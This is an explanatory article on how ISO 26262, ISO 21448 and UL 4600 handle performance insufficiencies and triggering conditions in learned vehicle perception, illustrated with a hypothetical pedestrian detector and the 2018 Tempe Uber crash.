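# Performance insufficiencies and triggering conditions: a third failure category for learned perception

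## What kinds of failure did vehicle safety standards recognise before learned perception?

A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a vehicle's technology can do, and a triggering condition is the circumstance on the road that turns the limit into hazardous behaviour. If a camera system recognises people poorly at dusk, that weakness is a performance insufficiency, and a person in dark clothes who crosses the road at dusk is a triggering condition. Both terms come from ISO 21448, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022 for vehicles whose safety depends on sensing their surroundings. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, covers the same shortfalls with a different approach. Much of the sensing in such vehicles now relies on machine learning, and a learned component can contribute to a crash even when every circuit works and the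 code has no mistakes.

The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with two kinds of fault. ISO derived it from IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, and published the first edition in 2011 and the second in 2018. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) give the example of an airbag that might inflate for no reason. To address this hazard, engineers set a safety goal that the airbag inflates only in a crash that requires it. They can meet the goal with two accelerometers mounted in different directions and two separate firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag inflates.

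### Random hardware faults

Suppose a memory cell in a power-steering controller breaks and always reads zero from then on. The broken cell is a fault, an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. The controller now uses a torque value that differs from the one the sensor delivered, and this discrepancy is an error. If the motor then turns the wheel when the driver did not ask for it, the steering has stopped performing its function as required, which is a failure. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) reproduces these definitions from ISO 26262, along with that of a random hardware failure, which can occur unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution.

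The probability distribution is what makes a rate possible. Nobody can tell which cell will break, or when, but a great many similar cells have broken before, and reliability handbooks record how often. Engineers express the result in FIT, short for "failures in time", where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Ten FIT is therefore

$$\frac{10}{10^{9}\ \text{hours}} = 10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}.$$

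This figure is also the hardware target for the standard's most demanding class of function. ISO 26262 sorts safety goals into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A, the least stringent, to D. Engineers assign the level by judging how severe the harm could be, how often people would be exposed to the situation, and how well those involved could control the outcome. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) gives the ASIL D limit as fewer than 10⁻⁸ violations of the safety goal per hour from random hardware failures. ASIL C allows ten times as many, ASIL B has the same limit as C but only as a recommendation, and ASIL A has no numerical target. Over 9,500 hours of operation, which the article treats as typical for a car's lifetime, a system exactly at the ASIL D limit has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of violating its goal,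 or about 95 violations in a fleet of a million cars.

The target applies to the safety goal as a whole, so a single part may have a failure rate above 10 FIT if something else catches its failures. *In Compliance* describes a power-steering system in which the chip that drives the motor has an estimated 28 FIT for a failure that could cause unwanted steering. A current check detects about 90% of these failures and cuts the power. The undetected failures amount to 2.8 FIT, which is within the target, and the other 25.2 FIT cause harm only if the check has also failed.

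These numbers are estimates based on simplifications. Failure rates normally start high, settle, and rise again as parts wear out. Functional safety standards do not support metrics built on a changing rate, so engineers use a constant, deliberately pessimistic one, as Texas Instruments explains in its guidance on its own chips. The *In Compliance* article adds that component data vary widely, and that analysts tend to treat events as independent when observation would show that they are correlated. The estimates are still based on a physical population of parts.

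### Systematic faults

A coding error, by contrast, is present in every car with the faulty software from the day the car leaves the factory. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. The error takes effect whenever the two accesses coincide. A driver may experience the result as a random glitch, but its cause is fixed, and only a change to the design or to the way the system was made will remove it.

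Systematic faults come from mistakes in specifying, designing, coding or manufacturing a product, so they can occur in hardware as well as software. Texas Instruments (2020) gives the examples of a design bug in a silicon chip and a car whose specification calls for square wheels.

Handbooks give no failure rate for a software fault. Code does not wear out, so there is no ageing process to measure. A thousand cars running identical software are not a thousand independent trials, since conditions that make one fail will make them all fail. Engineers can remove the bugs they know about, so only the unknown bugs are left to estimate, and nobody has a count of those. One could try to measure the total by testing, but *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that reaching high confidence in software reliability this way would take impracticably long.

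Software still has a failure frequency, because traffic produces the circumstances that expose a given bug at some rate, whether or not anyone knows that rate. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, accept that a conventional program has an "error rate" in this loose sense, but point out that ISO 26262 does not rely on measuring it. The standard relies on the principle that developing software with enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

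In practice, rigour means following a prescribed sequence of work. Engineers identify hazards, set safety goals, and refine the goals into requirements for the system and then for its hardware and software. They check each refinement against the one above it and test the finished parts against their requirements. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, including coding guidelines, design reviews and measures of how much code the tests exercise. The higher the ASIL, the more strongly the standard recommends the stricter methods. An ASIL is therefore mainly a grade of development effort. The standard attaches probabilistic targets to it only for random hardware failures, so a steering system that meets a 10 FIT target has not met any numerical target for bugs in its code.

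The work ends in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under ISO 26262, the argument links each hazard to a safety goal, each goal to requirements, and each requirement to test results showing that the product meets it.

### How a learned detector works

A detector turns sensor data into a list of objects. The data may be a camera image, which is a grid of brightness and colour values, or a cloud of points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

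Developers train a model to pick out pedestrians in this data instead of writing rules for doing so. The model is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. People first draw a box around each object in a collection of images and label it, for example as "pedestrian" or "car". A training program then runs the model on these images, compares its output with the boxes and labels, and adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer together. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the numbers and install the model in the vehicle.

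On the road, the model produces candidate boxes for each image, and each box has a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score should match how often the model is right. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example that about 80% of objects detected with a score of 0.8 should be correct detections. Other software then discards every box that scores below a threshold set by the developers, and may run plausibility checks on the rest. The remaining boxes go to the planner, which decides where the vehicle should drive and when it should brake.

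Two kinds of detection error can reach the planner. A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. A false detection, or false positive, is a report of an object that is not there, or a report that gives a real object the wrong label. A missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, and a false detection can make the car brake hard when the road ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind.

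The threshold trades one error for the other, as an invented set of four candidate boxes, all labelled "pedestrian", makes clear:

| What is really in the box | Score | Threshold at 0.6 | Threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in full view | 0.92 | Reported | Reported |
| Postbox | 0.55 | Discarded | False detection |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | 0.38 | Missed | Reported |
| Shadow on the road | 0.12 | Discarded | Discarded |

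Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 recovers the half-hidden pedestrian but also causes the postbox to be detected as a pedestrian. No threshold gets all four boxes right, because the postbox scores higher than a real person. Better training or a better sensor might make the person score higher than the postbox. Changing the threshold cannot do this, nor can it recover a pedestrian for whom the model produced no box.

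Cameras deliver many images a second, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may find them in the next, early enough for the car to stop. The danger is a long run of misses, so Burton wants developers to limit the number of successive errors as well as the average rates of missed and false detections.

### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

The methods of ISO 26262 depend on having a requirement to check the product against. Developers can refine "The airbag fires only in a crash that calls for it" into accelerations and times, but "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is much harder to refine. Burton lists what the phrase leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the detector must find one, how much of the body another object may hide, and how many consecutive errors the vehicle can tolerate. Developers can put numbers to the last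 three, but the first is difficult to specify. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that people grasp such everyday categories partly through examples, and that rules capture them only in part. A rule requiring two legs and an upright posture would miss a wheelchair user or a child bending down to pick up a ball.

Labelled images only partly make up for the lack of a written specification. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, including inputs nobody has yet seen, whereas a training set covers only the images it contains. For any other image, developers rely on the model to respond much as it would to similar training images, and it does not always do so. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes several ways this can fail. The data may have gaps, or people may have drawn boxes badly. Training also tends to favour common cases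 over rare ones, and a model can learn to rely on the wrong feature. One system built to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods still apply when a component has no specification or an uninterpretable implementation. They marked each method as applicable or not, and weighted it by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the methods of either kind still applied, even if engineers could understand the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, as with most neural networks, nearly all the testing methods still applied, but only about a quarter of the verification methods did. A pedestrian detector usually has both problems. These scores are only rough estimates because they depend on the researchers'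 own judgement of each method.

Developers can narrow the task by restricting where the vehicle drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather, light, speed and traffic conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The National Academies give the example of a system that works only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Engineers describe what can happen within an ODD as scenarios, which set out how a traffic situation develops over time, including the road layout, the conditions and what each road user does. For example, a van stands at the kerb, a child steps out from behind it, and the car approaches at 40 km/h. A narrow ODD leaves fewer scenarios to consider, but still far more than anyone could list. The vehicle may also depend on a learned component to recognise that it has left its ODD, for instance when fog has set in.

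If the detector from the table were running in that street with its threshold at 0.6, it would give the child, half hidden by the van, a score of 0.38. The software would discard the box, as designed, and the planner would receive no pedestrian. The hardware targets would not apply, because no part has broken and the memory still holds the trained numbers that the developers approved. The program also runs as written and meets its specification, so a code review would find nothing to correct.

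ISO 26262 assumes a function that is safe as long as it works as intended, and it excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope. In the introduction to *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), the committee acknowledges that a system free of the faults covered by ISO 26262 can still behave hazardously because it fails to perceive its environment correctly, and it singles out machine learning as an area where this matters.

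The same division appears in work on sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a light detector that has lost sensitivity as a random hardware failure and a firmware crash as a systematic one. It classes the scattering of a sensor's signal by airborne particles as a performance limitation under ISO 21448. Some of its cases, such as a sensor that has drifted out of calibration with age, can fall under either standard, depending on the analysis. Engineers also disagree about whether the case of the half-hidden child represents a new category of failure or a systematic fault.

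## What do performance insufficiency and triggering condition mean in ISO 21448?

ISO 21448 treats a case like the half-hidden child as a chain of causes that starts with a weakness in the system and ends with an injury. It defines performance insufficiencies and triggering conditions by what they lead to, so the two terms make sense only as parts of that chain.

### The causal chain

The general term for the weakness is functional insufficiency. It covers performance insufficiencies, such as the detector's low scores for half-hidden people, and insufficiencies of specification, which are flaws or gaps in what the engineers asked for. The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2021 gives as examples a driving function that does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front and a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps.

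A limit is a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. The same condition applies to insufficiencies of specification. Until engineers have established that link, the draft lets them call it a "potential functional insufficiency". A camera's poor performance in the dark is therefore not a performance insufficiency in a car that drives itself only by day, but it may become one if the manufacturer extends the operational design domain (ODD) to the evening.

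A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It can be ordinary and harmless in itself, such as a van at the kerb.

The definitions also cover misuse. Opening a door so that it blocks a sensor's view is direct misuse, which the draft treats as a possible triggering condition. Indirect misuse leaves the driver unable to control the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, for instance because they have stopped watching the road. A system can have a functional insufficiency simply because it cannot prevent, or detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable misuse of this kind.

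The rest of the chain describes what the vehicle does and what comes of it. For the child who steps out from behind the van, it might look like this:

| Link | Meaning | The half-hidden child |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A technical limit or a flawed specification | The detector scores half-hidden people too low |
| Triggering condition | The condition that activates it | A van covers half of the child's body |
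| Hazardous behaviour | Vehicle behaviour that can lead to a hazard | The car carries on at 40 km/h |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The car is too fast to stop for someone stepping out |
| Hazardous event | The hazard meets conditions in which it can do harm | The child is in the car's path |
| Harm | Injury or damage to a person's health | The car hits the child |

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated vehicle behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The sensors' limited ability to observe the load of a truck ahead is a performance insufficiency, and the ice is the triggering condition. As a result, the vehicle keeps its usual distance when it should drop back. Such failures to act make up a large share of hazardous behaviour. The short distance is a hazard, but it leads to a hazardous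 event only when the ice starts to fall.

In the same example, the engineers have also specified a poor evasive manoeuvre for falling loads, which is an insufficiency of specification. Now the falling ice is the triggering condition. The vehicle swerves, which creates two hazards, because it may hit a car in the next lane or roll over and injure its own occupants. If a collision-avoidance system cuts the swerve short to avoid the other car, the ice may still hit the vehicle. Two different weaknesses can therefore lead to the same injury, and one behaviour, such as the swerve, can lead to several.

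Some examples in ISO 21448 treat a collision as the hazard. Putze and colleagues instead treat the short distance before the collision as the hazard, because an emergency stop can still help at that point.

### The missing definition

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied how engineers are meant to validate SOTIF quantitatively under the standard, and found that its terms are not coherently defined. The 2022 edition defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. It defines both kinds of insufficiency, and the triggering condition, as contributing to hazardous behaviour. But it never defines hazardous behaviour, and neither does ISO 26262, which supplies the terms ISO 21448 leaves undefined.

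The standard's diagrams suggest that hazardous behaviour is behaviour that functional insufficiencies cause once a triggering condition has activated them, and that can lead to a hazard. As a definition, this would be circular, because the definitions of functional insufficiency, triggering condition and hazard already depend on hazardous behaviour. SOTIF, the standard's main objective, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, so it lacks a clear definition too.

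The repair is to start from harm and build upwards:

1. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, as in ISO 26262.
2. A hazard is a potential source of harm. This is the general definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, and it does not mention a cause.
3. Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard.
4. Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies keep their 2022 definitions.

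The definitions are no longer circular. The change replaces one definition, adds another and leaves the two central terms as they were.

ISO 21448 does not specify how readily a behaviour must lead to a hazard before it counts as hazardous. Almost anything a moving car does can lead to a hazard, so engineers have to draw the line themselves. The 2021 ISO draft lets them do this with an acceptance criterion made up of physical parameters that mark the point at which a behaviour becomes hazardous. For unwanted braking, these might be a deceleration and a duration. Two teams that draw the line in different places will count different numbers of hazardous behaviours in the same test drive, so the gap matters most to anyone who wants to measure the rate of hazardous behaviours.

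Putze and colleagues found similar problems with the related terms "exposure" and "controllability", which ISO 21448 takes from ISO 26262. The definition of exposure refers to a failure mode, although nothing has failed in a SOTIF case. The definition of controllability counts only people's reactions, although a driverless vehicle has to control the situation itself. The researchers propose rewording the definition of exposure and adding the system to the definition of controllability.

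Even with consistent terms, a further difficulty remains because the standard defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality. Putze and colleagues point out that what society demands, what engineers intend and what they write down can all differ, but the definition covers only what they write down.

### From "triggering event" to "triggering condition"

ISO started work on the subject in 2016 and published a preliminary version as a Publicly Available Specification in January 2019. That version used the term "triggering event". When discussing misuse, for example, ISO referred to an event that could directly trigger a hazardous event. By January 2021 the draft standard used "triggering condition" but still used "performance limitation", which became "performance insufficiency" in the final text of June 2022.

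In the foreword to the 2022 edition, ISO says only that the committee reworked the definitions, "in particular to clarify the hazard model". The standard's definition of an event suggests why the word "event" was dropped. It defines an event as an "occurrence at a point in time", and the draft's examples are a tree falling 50 metres ahead and a traffic light turning green. Many of the circumstances that expose a detector's limits last much longer, such as fog that persists for hours or a van that stands at the kerb all day.

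The causal claim also became weaker between the draft and the final text. The draft described an insufficiency of specification as "leading to" hazardous behaviour in combination with triggering conditions, while the 2022 edition describes it as "contributing to" such behaviour. The newer wording suits cases in which several weaknesses act together and none would be enough alone.

The 2022 edition is still current, but a revision is under way. ISO lists the standard as "to be revised", and work on a second edition began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of DIN, the German standards institute. By 3 July 2026 the second edition had reached the working draft stage at ISO. National standards bodies still have to vote on a public draft. The first edition was published 14 months after the equivalent vote ended.

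### The four scenario areas

Triggering conditions occur in scenarios, and ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous and whether the developers know of them. This gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Area 2 shrinks when developers change the system to handle a known hazardous scenario. Area 3 shrinks when they discover such scenarios, which at first only moves them into Area 2. Suppose nobody has tested the detector with children who step out from behind vans, so the scenario is in Area 3. When a test driver reports a near miss, the scenario moves to Area 2. The developers retrain the detector, repeat the test successfully, and can then count the scenario as part of Area 1.

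Scenarios can also move from safe to hazardous. If the developers fix the problem by lowering the detector's threshold, the car may start to brake for postboxes. Driving past a postbox, which was in Area 1, would then be hazardous, and nobody would know unless somebody repeated the old tests. The areas therefore describe one version of a system in one ODD, and an update can change which scenarios belong in each area.

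The size of an area depends on how often its scenarios occur in traffic, as well as on how many there are. A single hazardous scenario that occurs every day can carry more risk than a thousand that almost never occur.

### Clauses 5 to 13 as a loop

Most of the standard describes how developers move scenarios out of Areas 2 and 3. Clause 5 covers specification and design, in which developers write down what the function should do, which sensors and algorithms it relies on, and which performance insufficiencies they already know of, with a countermeasure for each. For an automated shuttle in a town centre, they might note that its detector has trouble with partly hidden people and add a second camera with a different view of the kerb.

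Under Clause 6, the developers then identify which vehicle behaviour could hurt someone, regardless of its cause. The shuttle could fail to brake for a pedestrian, or brake hard for no reason. For each hazardous event, the developers consider how severe the harm could be and how well the people involved could control the situation, as under ISO 26262, but they do not assign an ASIL. They only decide whether severity scores zero, meaning no harm, or controllability scores zero, meaning people can generally control the situation. If either is zero, they record the evidence. Otherwise, they set an acceptance criterion.

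Putze and colleagues see this as a step back from ISO 26262. Developers assign no grades and leave out how often people will be exposed, and the standard gives no general reason why this should be enough. A severity of zero is also odd in principle, because a hazard is by definition a potential source of harm.

An acceptance criterion can take forms other than a crash rate. The 2021 draft gives the example of one accident in a certain number of kilometres, with the number taken from traffic statistics. It also suggests comparing an unwanted steering movement by a lane-keeping system with the push of a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

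Under Clause 7, developers look for potential functional insufficiencies, and for the conditions that could trigger them, in the planning algorithms, the sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. They then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. According to Putze and colleagues, it is acceptable only if the residual risk of a hazardous event is lower than the acceptance criterion allows and no known scenario puts specific road users at unreasonable risk. The second requirement is there because a low average risk can hide a high risk to a small group, such as wheelchair users.

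If the response is not acceptable, Clause 8 offers several kinds of remedy. Developers can modify the system, for example with a better sensor. They can restrict the function, so that the shuttle passes parked vans at walking pace or stays in its depot after dark. They can also hand control to a driver in situations the system cannot manage, or take measures against misuse. Any of these remedies changes the specification, so developers update the documents from Clause 5 and repeat the analysis. For instance, if the shuttle slows down to pass parked vans, impatient drivers may overtake it, which is a new scenario to assess.

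Once the developers no longer find anything unacceptable in their analysis, they plan their tests under Clause 9. They set validation targets, such as a number of hours to drive without an incident, and explain why reaching those targets would show that the system meets the acceptance criteria. This explanation can be quantitative or qualitative.

Clause 10 deals with known scenarios. Developers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then test the whole vehicle. The clause's title in the 2021 draft referred to "known hazardous scenarios", but ISO dropped "hazardous" from the final title. That makes sense, because developers often have to run the test to learn whether a scenario is hazardous. Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios, which developers can find only by exposing the vehicle to situations they did not choose, for instance in long drives on public roads. If they discover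 a new hazardous scenario, they return to Clause 8.

Clause 12 covers reviewing the evidence and recommending for or against release. Clause 13 covers the period after release, when the manufacturer watches for incidents in the field, evaluates them and resolves the problems they reveal. The 2019 specification had no such clause. The committee added one when extending the standard to all levels of driving automation, from driver assistance to vehicles that need no driver. Monitoring after release is hard to do without for a learned detector, because no test programme can show that Area 3 is empty.

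### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, was driving itself with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the system recorded.

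The system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have played a part. Radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). That was time enough to stop. The system tracked her from then on, but it kept changing its classification of what it was tracking:

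| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
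| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two design rules produced the predicted paths. First, the software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along it. Second, the software discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed. It then had no record of the woman's movement across the road, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car.

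The NTSB describes the system's "functional limitations" but does not sort them into ISO 21448's categories, so classifying them that way is an interpretation of its findings. The standard also would not have applied, because ISO had not yet published even the preliminary version and the standard covers series-production vehicles, not prototypes. The case still fits the chain well because the record is detailed enough to separate the two kinds of insufficiency.

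The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The engineers wanted the system to recognise pedestrians, and it could do so in other circumstances, but it never classified this woman as one. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Darkness may have contributed, although street lights lit the road and the recorded classifications came from radar and lidar, which do not depend on daylight.

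The treatment of people who cross outside a crosswalk was an insufficiency of specification. The software did not assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Better sensors would not have fixed this. The rule that discarded earlier positions was also an insufficiency of specification, since the software did what its designers had specified.

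Neither weakness fully explains the crash on its own. If the system had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross, even with no goal assigned to her. It could also have detected that something was moving across the road, whatever the label, if it had kept her earlier positions. The unstable classification was so harmful because the design rules made every prediction depend on it.

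The hazardous behaviour was again an omission, as the car did not slow down for the woman. It lost a little speed before hitting her at 39 mph, but only because it was preparing for a right turn. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and a third design decision took effect. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

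The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In ISO 21448's terms, her distraction resembles indirect misuse, since it left no one ready to control the car's hazardous behaviour. It was also foreseeable, because research had long shown that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.

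Part of Uber also knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, but the software's design did not account for it. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it. Under ISO 21448, this scenario would have belonged in the Clause 7 analysis long before that night. Uber may not have known how the system would respond to a person pushing a bicycle, which would put that narrower scenario in Area 3.

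Uber's response resembles the remedies of Clause 8. Uber modified the system so that the software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road wherever they were, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and no longer held back emergency braking. It also left Volvo's collision-avoidance system on during automated driving. Uber had previously disabled that system because its radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Uber also restricted the function, resuming tests in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car.

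Uber then ran the data from the crash through a newer version of the software. In the simulation, it correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake early enough to avoid her. This result comes from Uber's test of its own software. The new version also improved both classification and the prediction rules, so the simulation doesn't show how much either change would have achieved alone.

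## How does UL 4600 deal with the same shortfalls?

ISO 21448 has developers repeat a cycle of analysis, testing and redesign, while UL 4600 sets out what their safety case has to cover and lets them choose how to do it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US non-profit organisation that develops safety standards, published the first edition in April 2020. UL's standards body announced the third edition, which is still current and extended the scope to trucks, in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

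UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL (2023) excludes how well a person supervises the vehicle or takes back control of it. For example, if a driverless car wrongly tries to hand control to a passenger with three seconds' warning, the standard covers the attempt but not whether three seconds is long enough. It also excludes road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a human operator, so it would not have covered the operator's inattention in Tempe. ISO 21448 also applies to driver assistance.

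UL 4600 covers more sources of risk than ISO 21448. A single safety case addresses functional insufficiencies, broken parts and coding errors, along with maintenance, software updates, and any infrastructure or remote services the vehicle's safety depends on. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, describes it as an umbrella in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Developers can use conformance to ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 as part of their safety argument, but they don't have to use either standard.

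### The safety case and its prompts

A safety case is structured as a tree. The top claim is about the whole vehicle, for example that it is acceptably safe in a particular town centre. Developers break this down into narrower claims, such as that the vehicle avoids pedestrians, and break those down further, such as that its detector finds half-hidden people early enough for it to stop. Each branch ends in evidence, such as test results.

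UL 4600 does not set the level of risk that the top claim has to meet. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the safety case decides what safe means and then has to argue that the vehicle achieves it. The test applies to the vehicle's overall risk, which UL 4600 highly recommends finding by adding up the individual risks. UL 4600 treats how much risk society should accept as a matter of policy and ethics, outside the standard.

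UL 4600 does not prescribe a technology or a way of designing the vehicle. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, told Mobility Engineering Technology for its article *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

Most of the standard's 291 pages consist of numbered clauses, each with a list of "prompt elements" that developers have to consider. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five grades of prompt element: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall, which is a mistake to avoid. For example, developers are required to back hard-to-reproduce evidence with measurements from operation, but using metrics to evaluate the company's safety culture is only highly recommended.

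Koopman tells engineers daunted by the length of these lists that they only have to do what matters, and that the lists are there to help them avoid overlooking any of it. Developers can leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle. UL also expects them to add their own, because it regards its lists as incomplete and its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

A safety case must still cover conditions excluded from the operational design domain (ODD). UL gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Snow may still fall during a trip, contrary to the forecast, so the developers argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane. Another vehicle may run into the stopped one, so the developers also need evidence that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the occasional stop to be acceptable. Similarly, a shuttle limited to daylight would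 need an argument about what happens when a storm darkens the sky at noon.

### What an assessor checks

UL 4600 provides for two checks of the safety case. In a self-assessment, experts from the development team examine its technical substance. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. The assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard, and the company can keep the case secret. UL revised the assessment requirements in 2022, after Koopman gave this account, so the current edition may differ in some details.

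An audit of this kind can find a claim about night driving that has no test results to support it. If there are results, the audit is less likely to reveal that they are misleading because nobody in the test images wore dark clothes. Finding that flaw depends more on the self-assessment, which is done by people who helped to build the system.

Some companies go to an outside firm anyway. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, had the engineering firm Edge Case review its safety case against UL 4600, ISO 26262 and US government guidance. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the review took three months and covered the structure of the argument and a representative sample of the evidence. Edge Case found the safety case well structured and actively maintained, but that finding does not measure how often Aurora's trucks fail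 to detect a pedestrian. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora says he did not influence the findings.

### Perception and machine learning

UL 4600 requires developers to address the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data, and of incomplete or biased data used to train and test a model. In ISO 21448's terms, these are sources of performance insufficiencies. Many of UL 4600's prompts about weather, roads and other people describe what ISO 21448 would call potential triggering conditions. UL's description of the standard's scope does not use the terms "functional insufficiency" or "triggering condition".

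ISO 21448 has developers link a triggering condition to hazardous behaviour, but a UL 4600 prompt needs no such link. Developers have to consider snow, for example, even if they have no reason to think it will confuse their detector. UL 4600 also lists hardware and software defects separately from misleading sensor data and biased training data, but the classification has little effect on the argument because all of them add to the same overall risk.

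The draft that UL put to a vote in December 2019, which is nearly identical to the first edition, has separate sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a developer who claims that perception performs acceptably must support the claim with at least the rates of missed and false detections. UL does not prescribe how to run the tests. It revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in the 2022 edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, so the exact wording may have changed.

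A model with high overall accuracy can still have a serious weakness. Kaushik Madala, a safety engineer interviewed in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, gives the example of a model that recognises pedestrians with 95% accuracy. That figure averages over age groups, clothing styles and other differences between pedestrians, so the model may do much worse with some people. Madala wants metrics broken down by these attributes and by the conditions of the ODD. He also warns that engineers tend to assume nobody crosses a highway on foot, although about 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur on freeways and highways.

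What a vehicle must recognise depends on where it drives. One of UL's examples is a farm field used as an overflow car park, with cows and hay bales scattered across it. Another is a street outside a burning building, where fire hoses cross the road, debris falls and injured people call for a driverless car to take them to hospital. If a detector was trained on ordinary street images, few or none of those images may include such objects. If the ODD includes these places, the safety case has to cover them. The vehicle doesn't have to provide full service there, but the developers must show that the risk is acceptable.

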